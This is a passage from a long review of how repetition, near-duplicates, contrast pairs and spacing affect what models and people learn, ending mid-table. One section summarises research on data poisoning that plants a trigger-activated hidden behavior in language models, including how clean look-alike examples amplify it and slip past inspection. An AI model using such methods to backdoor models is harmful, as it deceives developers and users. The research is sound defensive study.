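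Even by this strict measure, the models had always memorized some strings by the time they predicted new strings best, because a model starts to memorize different strings at different times. While it memorizes one string, it may still be learning patterns that help it predict others, so its average loss on new strings keeps falling. Stopping training early enough to prevent all memorization would also keep the model from learning the language as well as it could.

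This overlap does not show that memorization is harmless. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a training method that temporarily shows a model fewer of the strings it has already learned and is likely to memorize. The method reduced memorization, made learning more even across strings, and often improved average performance on new strings. But it also gave the model more practice on strings it had not yet learned, which could explain the improvement. In that case, memorization hurts performance because part of the training goes to familiar strings, not because storing them damages the model.

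### Increasing memorization directly

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, increased memorization without changing the training data or the number of repeats. They changed the loss instead:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The sharpened loss multiplies the scores by 10 first. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and the right one is behind by 1 point. The right token then has an ordinary probability of 27%, so the ordinary loss is 1.3, while the sharpened loss is 10. If the right token is ahead by 1 point, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the sharpened loss is almost zero. Raising α therefore pushes the model much harder to rank every token of its training text first, which exact recall requires.

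Zhang and Emami trained six models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, at six values of α from 0 to 1. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they included 50 questions with their answers several times in the training data and held out another 950. Accuracy on the 50 questions rose with α for every model on every test. On average, raising α from 0 to 1 increased that accuracy by about 10 percentage points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the held-out questions stayed about the same.

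They explain the stable accuracy on held-out questions by arguing that the sharpened loss mainly reinforces predictions the model is already confident about. Under their own formula, however, the loss has almost no further effect on a token that is clearly ahead and acts mostly on tokens the model still gets wrong. The accuracy result doesn't depend on this explanation. The loss also affected more than the repeated questions, since text that occurred only once in the training data became easier for the models to predict.

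So models can memorize more without generalizing less, at least when they have little to memorize. The inserted questions were a small amount of text, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found clear damage when 3 to 10% of training tokens came from a repeated pool. An average over held-out questions can also hide harm to the few that closely resemble a memorized one, as happened with the paired questions in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

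### Facts first learned by rote

Memorized text can be the starting point for generalization. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) first had models memorize invented facts in a form with almost no meaning. Each line contained a name, a made-up symbol that stood for a relation such as "mother", and a second name. After 20 epochs, the researchers fine-tuned the models on some of the same facts, written as ordinary questions and answers, and then tested them on other wordings of the questions.

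The experiment used 100 facts for each of five relations. After the rote phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. One epoch of fine-tuning on 50 facts per relation, using a single wording, raised accuracy to 76%. With ten wordings, accuracy reached 91%. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after fine-tuning only in English.

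The model had apparently learned that the symbol and the question expressed the same relation, rather than just learning to produce the second name whenever it saw the first. After fine-tuning, it remained unlikely to give the memorized name when it saw only the first name or an unrelated question.

Wu and colleagues tested whether further memorization would interfere by starting the second phase after different amounts of first-phase training. The table shows results for 100 facts about authors, after one epoch of fine-tuning on 50 of them with a single wording.

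| Epochs of rote learning | Recall in the memorized form | Accuracy with the practiced wording | Accuracy with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The jump between 3 and 6 epochs is unsurprising, since a model cannot retrieve facts it has not yet learned. In the later rows, repeating the facts long after the model could recite them all did not make it less able to use them. After 10 or 20 epochs of rote learning, eight epochs of fine-tuning on just one fact in question form were enough for the model to answer about 75% of newly worded questions.

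This is a limited kind of generalization, because the model only had to retrieve a memorized answer when asked a new question. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not do this after memorizing one biography per person. The difference probably lies in what the models memorized. A fixed biography lets a model predict one fact from the others, but Wu and colleagues' models could predict the answer only from the name and the symbol, so even rote learning had to connect the answer to the name. Wu and colleagues' models also knew ordinary language beforehand, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's.

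## How small differences between near-identical examples change what is learned

Many redundant examples in real collections share a template and differ in a name, a number or a few words. They fall between a fixed text, like Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, and a thorough rewrite. A model trained on them can memorize the shared wording, as it can with exact copies. It can also learn a rule if the differences show which parts belong together or which part decides the answer.

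### What a near-copy is worth

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy adds to memorization compared with an exact copy. They studied "fuzzy duplicates", passages that match except that some tokens are missing, replaced or moved.

The researchers generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into public-domain books, each as the original plus nine altered versions. They then trained an existing language model on the books for one epoch and used its loss to guess which of the 200 original passages were in the training data. The test's score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a passage from the books as more likely to have been in the training data than one left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They repeated the training with exact copies to find how many gave the same score. The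 table shows results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one altered version, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Chunks reordered, so that 10% of token pairs swap order | 0.53 |
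| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two versions of an example with a tenth of their tokens replaced increase memorization more than one exact copy does. Three other small models gave similar results.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Versions with 15 random tokens were worth 0.43 of a copy, more than any paraphrase, even though they no longer made sense in places. Among the paraphrases, those that kept more of the original's four-token runs were worth more. Kazdan and colleagues' results with translated pages seem to conflict with this, but they compared how two texts would change a model, whereas Shilov and colleagues tested memory for one particular wording and note that larger models may rely more on meaning. Developers who add reworded facts to training data benefit from the low value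 of paraphrases, which seem to do little to make a model memorize any one sentence.

### What filters for exact matches leave behind

A few well-placed changes can get near-copies of a passage past a filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examines ways for writers to detect whether a developer has trained a model on their work. The writer plants an unusual passage many times and later tests the model for signs that it was trained on that passage. The test's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one. The researchers then replaced one token in each quarter of the passage, at different positions in each version. The longest run shared by any two versions averaged 41 tokens, too short for the filter to remove, but the AUC was still 0.86.

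MinHash, which Lee and colleagues used to find near-duplicate documents, would also miss most such passages. Suppose one document is a single 100-token passage and another is the same passage with 10 tokens replaced at random. About 56 of the passage's 96 overlapping five-token runs survive the changes, so the two documents share 56 of 136 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.41. With Lee and colleagues' settings, MinHash has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of flagging the pair. The similarity is even lower if the passage sits inside two long documents that otherwise differ.

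To find out how common fuzzy duplicates are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens from which its builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times word for word. On average, each also had about 4,000 variants within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some variants came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow one template and change little besides the name. Removing every variant that shared a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. Each of these has at least 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, so together they would have the effect of at least 750 copies.

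The researchers deliberately picked heavily repeated passages, so these are not typical. They also estimated the counts from a 5% sample of the collection. But more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times.

The finding also affects how to read earlier studies of repeat count. Carlini and colleagues, for example, counted only exact copies in the Pile. When Shilov and colleagues sampled repeated passages from most of the same dataset, nearly 30% had at least one variant that differed in at most 4 of 100 tokens, and 10% had more such variants than exact copies. Some of the memorization those studies attribute to exact copies must therefore come from near-copies.

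A stricter filter would remove more variants, but also more useful text. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes a case that an exact-match filter would miss. One employee asks a chatbot to improve an email about a confidential project, another asks it to rewrite some slides, and a third asks for talking points. If a developer later trains a model on these conversations, it could piece together what they have in common.

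### When variation exposes what stays the same

In these experiments, the altered tokens were noise, and the models learned the rest of the passage despite them. Variation can also help a learner find a connection that it would otherwise miss. *Variability and detection of invariant structure* (Gómez, 2002) is the classic demonstration. Adults and 18-month-olds listened to strings of three invented words, such as "pel wadim rud". The first word determined the last, so "pel" always went with "rud", while the middle word varied within a fixed set. English has the same structure in "is cooking" and "is working", where "is" goes with "-ing" whatever the verb.

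Adults heard three-word strings whose middle word came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24 words. They then had to tell correct strings from incorrect ones such as "pel wadim jic", whose last word belonged with a different first word. Every pair of neighboring words in the incorrect strings had also occurred in training, so the adults could tell the strings apart only by the link between the first and last words. Both adults and infants learned this link only when the middle word came from the largest set.

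With two middle words, each follows "pel" half the time, so a learner can make some progress by tracking neighboring words. With 24, each follows "pel" only once in 24 strings, while "rud" still comes at the end every time. Gómez proposes that learners look for whatever is stable, and turn to the link between distant words when the links between neighbors become unreliable. Shuffled biographies had a similar effect on Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

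In *Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning*, Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues (2003) repeated the experiment with 60 students and added a condition with only one middle word. Every student heard 432 strings, with each first–last pair appearing 144 times, so only the number of distinct strings differed between conditions.

| Middle words | Distinct strings | Times each string was heard |
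|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 144 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 |
| 24 | 72 | 6 |

Accuracy rose gradually from 2 middle words to 24, although the rise from 12 to 24 was not significant, unlike in Gómez's study. But students who heard only three strings, all with the same middle word, also scored close to 100%, much better than those who heard six strings with 2 middle words. The students who heard three strings could have simply memorized them, so Onnis, Monaghan and colleagues (2004), in *Variability is the spice of learning*, tested another 36 students partly on strings with middle words they had never heard. Students trained with 1 or 24 middle words did well, and students trained with 2 did poorly.

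People who heard just three strings, 144 times each, learned a link that they could apply to new strings. Onnis and colleagues suggest that part of a string stands out when it varies much more, or much less, than the part next to it. With 24 middle words, the middle varies much more than the ends, and with one middle word, only the ends vary. With two middle words and three pairs of ends, both vary about equally, and learners can't tell which to attend to. This explanation fits the results, but each condition had only 12 students, and the number of middle words made no significant difference when Onnis and colleagues showed the strings on a screen instead of playing them.

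### Which rules a pair of examples leaves open

Gómez's strings had no labels. When examples do have labels, a small change can be informative in two ways, depending on whether the label changes too. Suppose that a learner has to sort restaurant comments into praise and complaints, and sees "The soup was good", labeled as praise, together with one other comment:

- **Copy:** "The soup was good" again (praise)
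- **Bread:** "The bread was good" (praise)
- **Burnt:** "The soup was burnt" (complaint)
- **Not:** "The soup was not good" (complaint)

The table lists six rules that the learner might adopt and shows which ones fit both comments in each pair.

| A comment is praise | Copy | Bread | Burnt | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| if it mentions soup | fits | fails | fails | fails |
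| only if it is exactly "The soup was good" | fits | fails | fits | fits |
| if it contains "good" | fits | fits | fits | fails |
| unless it contains "not" | fits | fits | fails | fits |
| if it contains "good" without "not" | fits | fits | fits | fits |

The copy rules nothing out, however often it appears. The bread comment rules out rote copying but not the idea that every comment is praise. The burnt and "not" comments each form a contrast pair with the original, in which one relevant feature changes and the label changes with it. Each pair shows that the label depends on that feature, but even together the two pairs do not rule out rote copying. Only the bread, burnt and "not" comments together narrow the list to a single rule, and that rule would still give the wrong label for "The soup was not bad".

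When several rules fit the examples, which one is learned depends on which is easiest for the learner. A learner that has seen only half of a contrast pair may get the other half wrong, as Wei and colleagues' models did with paired WinoGrande questions. Deduplication can cause this problem. Two long reviews that differ only in the word "not" are near-duplicates, and a filter that keeps only one of them deletes the contrast.

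### Training on contrast pairs

Researchers have tried to exploit this by asking people to edit existing training examples just enough to change the label. They call the result counterfactually augmented data. Much of this work uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, an editor might start with "A man plays a guitar on stage" and "A man is playing an instrument", where the second sentence follows from the first, and change the second to "A man is asleep", which contradicts the first. Researchers hope that a model trained on both versions will ignore accidental clues, such as words that happen to be common in one class, and so do better on text from other sources.

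Training on edited examples has given disappointing results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared adding edited examples with adding a similar number of ordinary new ones. The edited examples improved accuracy on text from other sources, but no more than the ordinary ones did. The gain over the original examples went along with a greater variety of word sequences, so the contrast between each original and its edited version may have contributed little. In some cases, the edited examples made models less reliable on test questions designed to be difficult. The paper concludes that collecting edits for training has no obvious value if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example.

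*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that models trained on one type of edit did poorly on test examples with other types. For example, a model that has seen only a pair of restaurant comments that differ by the word "not" may look for "not" and miss that a comment about burnt soup is a complaint. When the researchers increased the number of edit types without changing the size of the training set, accuracy on text from other sources improved.

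On SNLI, edited data was better than ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, ordinary data was better, probably because it covered more of the features that matter. This is a trade-off between contrast and coverage, since a thousand contrast pairs contain 2,000 examples but only about 1,000 different situations, half as many as 2,000 unrelated examples.

Ordinary training may also lose some of the information in a pair, because it treats the two versions as separate examples and ignores that one is an edit of the other. *PairCFR* (2024) proposes an additional training objective that directly compares the examples. It also describes an earlier method that aligns the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, with the difference between the original and edited versions.

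### When clean examples strengthen a weak lesson

Contrast can also teach a model something its developers do not want. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples to give a model a hidden behavior. Often the attacker wants the behavior to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In these experiments, the poisoning worked because the training data also included harmless examples of the same kind, which one would expect to weaken the attack.

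The simplest case used a small network that had already learned to recognize handwritten digits. The researchers trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then labeled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time. The researchers tested whether it had learned a general rule about the patch by adding the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network labeled only 9.8% of them as 7.

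Adding 9,000 correctly labeled, patch-free images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Without the patch, the figure stayed at or below 0.3%. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the original figure to 6.2%, so the larger training set was not the cause. In the original data, wrong labels always occurred with both the patch and a digit from 0 to 4, so the network could have linked them to either. The added images of 0 to 4 had correct labels, which ruled out the digits.

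Language models behaved similarly. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a certain name. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from such data if the two started out identical. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction in reply to requests without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many lists of the original kind, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. Clean examples had a similar but smaller effect when the training data showed a model cheating on tasks, raising the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7%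 when the trigger was present.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression in which the behavior can depend on the task, the trigger or both. The share of the behavior that carries over to new prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. The trigger is a small part of the input, so the model would have to change more to rely on it, and c is much larger than a. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

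| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Resemblance (q) | Share carried over (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 50,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |

Adding more examples with the same ambiguity does not resolve it, and neither does adding unrelated data. The experiments mostly support this. General instruction data had no effect in the German experiment and a weak effect in the cheating experiment. However, the formula cannot explain why one model learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean ones. It also leaves out the optimizer, which affected the result.

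The explanation resembles Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 theory of animal learning, in which an animal that always meets two cues together may connect an outcome with only one of them. If that cue then appears alone and nothing follows, the connection weakens, and the animal can learn to connect the outcome with the other cue instead.

Wei and colleagues' advice to dilute sensitive text in a larger corpus is about whether a model can recite that text, and they added ordinary web text with no special relation to it. Clarke and colleagues instead measured a behavior on new prompts, and the data they added matched the poison in everything except the trigger and the behavior. They used two small language models and poisoned data they built themselves, so it is unclear how often such a match arises by accident. But a developer who tested the 5,000 number lists separately would have found nothing wrong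 with them.

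## Whether the spacing and order of repetitions matter

People can compare two examples most easily if one comes directly after the other, so the order of a training set may change what they learn from it. People also remember an item better in the long term if they space out their study of it than if they study it the same number of times in a row. Psychologists have known about this spacing effect since the late 1800s, and researchers have found it even in sea slugs.

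The advantage of spacing appears only after a delay. Vlach and Kalish (2014), in *Temporal dynamics of categorization*, note that people often do better on massed material if the test comes immediately, because the material is still fresh. But people forget massed material faster, so they do better on spaced material in later tests. According to the leading explanation, people partly forget an item during a gap and have to work to retrieve it when they see it again, and this effort slows later forgetting.

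### Why psychologists expected gaps to hide a concept

Grouping examples together, rather than spacing them out, seemed better for induction, which means learning a category from its members. In 1977 the psychologist E. Z. Rothkopf remarked that "spacing is the friend of recall, but the enemy of induction". To recognize a painter's style, for example, people have to notice what the paintings share. If they see works by other painters in between, they may forget the relevant features of one painting before they see the next by the same painter.

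Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, found this argument so convincing that they expected to confirm it. Some indirect evidence also supported it. In 1956, Kurtz and Hovland had taught people categories of simple drawings, such as those with a circle near the top, and people did better on categories whose drawings they had seen in a row. In other experiments, the spacing effect shrank or disappeared when the repeats were paraphrases instead of exact copies, and it disappeared when people did not recognize a repeat. Different paintings by one artist are not repeats in this sense, so spacing seemed unlikely to help.

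### Paintings by twelve artists

Kornell and Bjork showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 artists, displaying each painting for three seconds with the artist's name below. They showed the paintings of six artists in a row, one artist at a time (massed), and interleaved those of the other six. The students then had to name the artists of new paintings. In the first round of the test, they were right 61% of the time for interleaved artists and 35% for massed ones. In a second version, 72 other students saw either only interleaved or only massed paintings, and the two groups scored 59% and 36% respectively.

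Most students did not realize that interleaving had helped. Although 78% of the first group did better on interleaved artists, 78% said afterwards that massing had been at least as effective. Kornell and Bjork suggest that a second painting in the same style is easy to take in, and that people mistake this ease for learning.

Interleaving improved students' knowledge of the styles as well as of the names. Because the first students might have learned the massed styles better but forgotten which name went with which, another 80 students had to say only whether each new painting was by an artist they had studied. They correctly accepted 77% of new paintings by interleaved artists and 67% by massed artists, and wrongly accepted similar paintings by other artists about equally often.

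Interleaving in these experiments put gaps between one artist's paintings and also placed different artists next to each other, which may have made their differences easier to see. Kornell and Bjork acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. They also devised a task in which massing was better. Students had to find the one word that completed six phrases, such as "____ cracker", "____ truck" and "____ arm" (the answer is "fire"). The students later remembered 34% of the answers if the six phrases had come in a row and 22% if phrases for different answers had been mixed, because mixing made the puzzles almost impossible to solve.

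### When mixing categories helps

*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 59 papers, covering 8,466 participants, that compared interleaving (mixing categories) with blocking (showing one category at a time). Interleaving had an average advantage of 0.42 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, but the advantage depended on the material.

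| Material | Advantage of interleaving (g) |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Words | −0.39 |

Interleaving also helped with artificial pictures, but had no clear effect with explanatory texts or flavors. Only a few studies used words, so blocking may have been better there because of the particular tasks in those studies. The overall average may also be too high, because studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Adjusting for these missing studies lowers the average to 0.29.

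The advantage of interleaving was larger when the categories resembled each other, and smaller when the members of each category resembled each other. Carvalho and Goldstone (2014), in *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning*, explain this by arguing that interleaving draws attention to differences between categories, while blocking draws attention to similarities within one. To tell two species of warbler apart, a learner needs to find the few features that differ, and alternating between the species makes those features easier to notice. If the members of a category look very different, the harder task is to find what they share, so it helps to see them together.

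In *What you learn is more than what you see*, Carvalho and Goldstone tested this directly by changing only the type of category. People learned better from interleaving when all the items looked alike and from blocking when they all looked different. Kornell and Bjork's word puzzles fit this pattern, since crackers, trucks and arms have little in common.

If interleaving helps by making differences easier to see, pauses between items should reduce the benefit. Brunmair and Richter found only 17 relevant results. In these, the advantage of interleaving was 0.73 when items followed each other immediately and 0.22, which was not significant, when there were pauses. It was 0.51 with distractors between items, so the pattern is not perfectly clear, but the gaps themselves are unlikely to explain most of the benefit for painters' styles.

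Interleaving improved memory for the examples as well as generalization. In 31 studies that tested both, its advantage was about as large for items people had studied as for new ones.

### Forgetting incidental details

Gaps could still help by causing some forgetting. Vlach, Sandhofer and Kornell (2008) pointed out that researchers did not know whether spacing helps people learn a category from examples that differ. Vlach and others later proposed that it does, because people forget some features faster than others. Each new dog a child meets is a reminder of the features it shares with earlier dogs, such as barking, but not of one dog's red collar, so the child remembers the barking and forgets the collar. Vlach and Kalish call this the forgetting-as-abstraction account.

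Forgetting alone would not produce this result. Suppose a child sees five dogs that all bark, each with one peculiarity of its own, and each appearance of a feature adds 1 to its strength in memory. Without forgetting, barking has a strength of 5 and each peculiarity a strength of 1. If every strength halves between one dog and the next, barking ends at 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 1.94, and the peculiarities average 0.39. The ratio is still 5 to 1. The account therefore also assumes, from research on the spacing effect, that retrieving a partly forgotten feature makes it more durable and that a new example prompts people to retrieve only the features it shares with earlier ones.

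Vlach and Kalish tested whether timing alone affects which features people generalize from. They taught 149 students ten categories of imaginary creatures, each with four typical features. Each typical feature appeared three times. Two were interleaved, appearing on trials 1, 6 and 11 with other creatures in between, and two were massed, appearing on trials 9, 10 and 11. Students then answered 20 questions asking which of three new creatures belonged to a category. One creature had the two interleaved features, one had the two massed features and one had only unfamiliar features.

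| Time of test | Choices based on massed features minus choices based on interleaved features |
|---|---|
| After each category | +9.5 |
| After all ten categories | +1.6 |
| 3 minutes later | −2.0 |
| 5 minutes later | −0.1 (not significant) |

The students seem to have generalized from whatever they could remember at the time. If they had only kept count of the features, they would have had no preference. The early preference for massed features may be partly due to how recently those features had appeared, but recency cannot explain the reversal after 3 minutes. The reversal was small, however, and 2 minutes later most students seemed to be guessing.

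The experiment also did not test the central claim that incidental features fade faster than shared ones, because the students chose only between features typical of the category. Brunmair and Richter found no sign that the advantage of interleaving grows with the delay before the test, though it should if interleaving mainly slowed forgetting.

### What a gap means for a neural network

The gap between repetitions of an example matters only because of the updates that take place during it. Each update adjusts the parameters to suit other examples, which can undo part of what the repeated example taught. If a developer pauses training for a month, the parameters do not change, so the pause itself causes no forgetting.

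Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this process in OLMo, a family of open language models. They continued training partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. A model saw some passages once, some ten times word for word, and some in ten different paraphrases. Successive exposures were 100 updates apart, with about 205,000 other training sequences between them.

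After every update, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to a missing phrase. They did this for a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that required combining several facts. Each exposure quickly raised the probability of the right phrase, which then sank again as training continued on other text. The models learned a fact by accumulating what remained of each rise. To compare rates of forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated what share of the total improvement survived after the last exposure:

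share kept = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (peak log probability − log probability before the first exposure)

The share fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so a model lost about as much between updates 10 and 100 as between updates 100 and 1,000. The table shows how steeply the share fell for the larger model at two stages of its original training. Higher numbers mean faster forgetting.

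| Test sentence | Copies, after 500 billion tokens | Paraphrases, after 500 billion tokens | Copies, after 1.5 trillion tokens | Paraphrases, after 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combining facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The model usually forgot more slowly after training on paraphrases than on exact copies, though not in the last comparison. Chang and colleagues suggest this explains why deduplication helps. But exact copies had at first improved the model more on all three tests, including the two that required generalization. By update 2,000, about 1,100 updates after the last exposure, the improvement from copies and paraphrases was about the same.

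Chang and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to estimate how long a model would take to lose all of the improvement. They call this interval the learnability threshold. If a fact returned only at longer intervals, each gain would disappear before the next exposure, and the model would never learn the fact however long it trained. They suggest that this explains why language models know little about obscure subjects. The threshold is an extrapolation, since the gap between exposures was always 100 updates. In 2026, Zuo and colleagues varied the gap and found that models could benefit from more repeats when the gaps were longer, but the text that filled the gaps may have helped too.

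The threshold also depends on batch size. When the researchers reduced it from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger rise, but the model forgot it faster. Measured in tokens, the estimated time to complete forgetting was dozens of times shorter. Faster forgetting may be one reason Min's models, when trained in small batches, could go through the same data more times before overfitting. If so, that would help a developer who has to repeat a small dataset, but make it harder for a model to retain facts that rarely recur.

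### Spacing changes in the training conditions

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Spacing effect improves generalization in biological and artificial systems*, report a benefit from spacing in both neural networks and fruit flies. In the networks, they spaced out the changes made by four standard techniques that improve generalization by adding variation during training or combining different states of a network. They did not put longer gaps between repeats of an example.

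| Technique | How it works | What the researchers spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | Covers a square patch of each training image | Changes in the size of the patch |
| Dropout | Switches off a random share of a network's units | Changes in the share switched off |
| Weight averaging | Averages a network's parameters from different points in training | Updates of the average |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" network partly on the outputs of a "teacher" | Updates of the teacher |

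In each case, the networks classified new images best at an intermediate interval. If the interval is too short, combining network states adds little because they are nearly identical, and if it is too long, they may be too different to combine well. An intermediate amount of variation also worked best. A regular schedule worked better than an irregular one with the same average frequency, so the timing of the changes mattered as well as their number. Each result is an average of only three runs.

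*Right Time to Learn* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the method for distillation in more detail. The researchers first trained the teacher for a set number of updates, then froze it while the student trained on the same batches. In ordinary online distillation, the two train together and the teacher changes at every update. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, spacing improved performance by up to 2.31% over ordinary online distillation and up to 3.34% over self-distillation, in which a network's deepest layer teaches its shallower ones. The researchers argue that a steadier teacher leads the student to parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, a property that often goes with better generalization.

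The fruit flies learned to respond to smells, with gaps of real time between repetitions. Longer gaps improved their performance on tests that differed slightly from training, and so did varying the smells during training. Sun and colleagues see a common principle in both systems, that learners generalize better if they combine varied experiences over time. But the network experiments never lengthened the gap between repetitions of the same image, so only the fly experiment tests the spacing effect as psychologists define it.

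### Scheduling repeats by how quickly a network forgets

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested something closer to the flashcard programs that show a word again when the user is about to forget it. They trained two image classifiers, already familiar with ordinary photographs, on retinal scans and on pictures of 200 bird species. After each epoch they recorded which training images each network classified correctly, and from this they estimated a forgetting rate λ for every image. If g is the number of epochs since the network last saw an image, then

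urgency = 1 − e^(−λ × g)

chance of selection ∝ e^(urgency / τ)

A smaller constant τ makes the schedule favor urgent images more strongly. For example, an image with λ = 0.5 that the network has not seen for three epochs has an urgency of 0.78. It is 2.2 times as likely to be chosen next as an image the network never forgets if τ is 1, and 13 times as likely if τ is 0.3.

Every schedule had the same training budget per epoch. Spaced schedules did not reliably improve accuracy over choosing images at random, and neither did starting with the easiest or the hardest images. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. At the strongest setting, the two networks classified 91.7% and 92.1% of new retinal scans correctly with the spaced schedule, compared with 91.3% and 91.8% with random selection.

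Daga and Ramu argue that extra reviews don't help because networks relearn so quickly. Among images forgotten at least once, a network had a 2 to 5% chance per epoch of forgetting a known image and a 47 to 70% chance of recovering a forgotten one, so it usually relearned a forgotten image within an epoch or two without extra review. People relearn more slowly, so a well-timed review helps them more. Unreliable estimates of λ are a less likely explanation, because how easily each image was forgotten correlated moderately across separate runs (0.37 to 0.59).

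The study cannot rule out a modest benefit, because with three runs per schedule it could reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more. The formula for urgency also assumes that memory of an image fades steadily, but fewer than 1% of images followed that pattern. Most of the others were either never forgotten or forgotten and then relearned, so a schedule based on a more accurate description of forgetting might work better.

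Random selection also spaces the repeats. On average it shows each image once per epoch, with more than a thousand others in between, so Daga and Ramu compared two spaced schedules and had no equivalent of massed practice. Order may matter more when a schedule keeps different kinds of examples apart, as when Charton and Kempe put repeated and new examples in separate batches. Daga and Ramu also describe an experiment by Kline, who removed one handwritten digit from a network's training data. The network gradually lost the ability to recognize that digit, and the rest of its training did not restore it, but spaced reviews did.

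## What repetition does when fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning means training a model further after it has learned from a large general collection of text. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, like Charton and Kempe's, have to learn the whole rule from their training examples. A pretrained language model has already processed many explanations, proofs and programs, so a few examples may be enough to draw out an ability it already has, such as working through problems step by step instead of guessing. But if fine-tuning is meant to teach the model something it lacks, such as a new fact, the examples have to contain it.

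Fine-tuning can raise test scores by teaching a model a new ability or by bringing out one it already had, so scores alone don't show which happened. Better evidence comes from fine-tuning on data that contains too little information to teach the ability. If a model gets better at mathematics in general after training on a single problem, it must already have had most of the ability.

### A small set of worked solutions, shown many times

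In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on long step-by-step solutions generated by another model. In the main comparison, each run had 51,200 updates. Each update used one solution, so a run could make, for example, one pass over 51,200 solutions or 32 passes over 1,600. The table shows average accuracy on three hard tests: the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

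| Epochs | Distinct solutions | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 76% | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92% | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98% | 39% | 38% | 26% |
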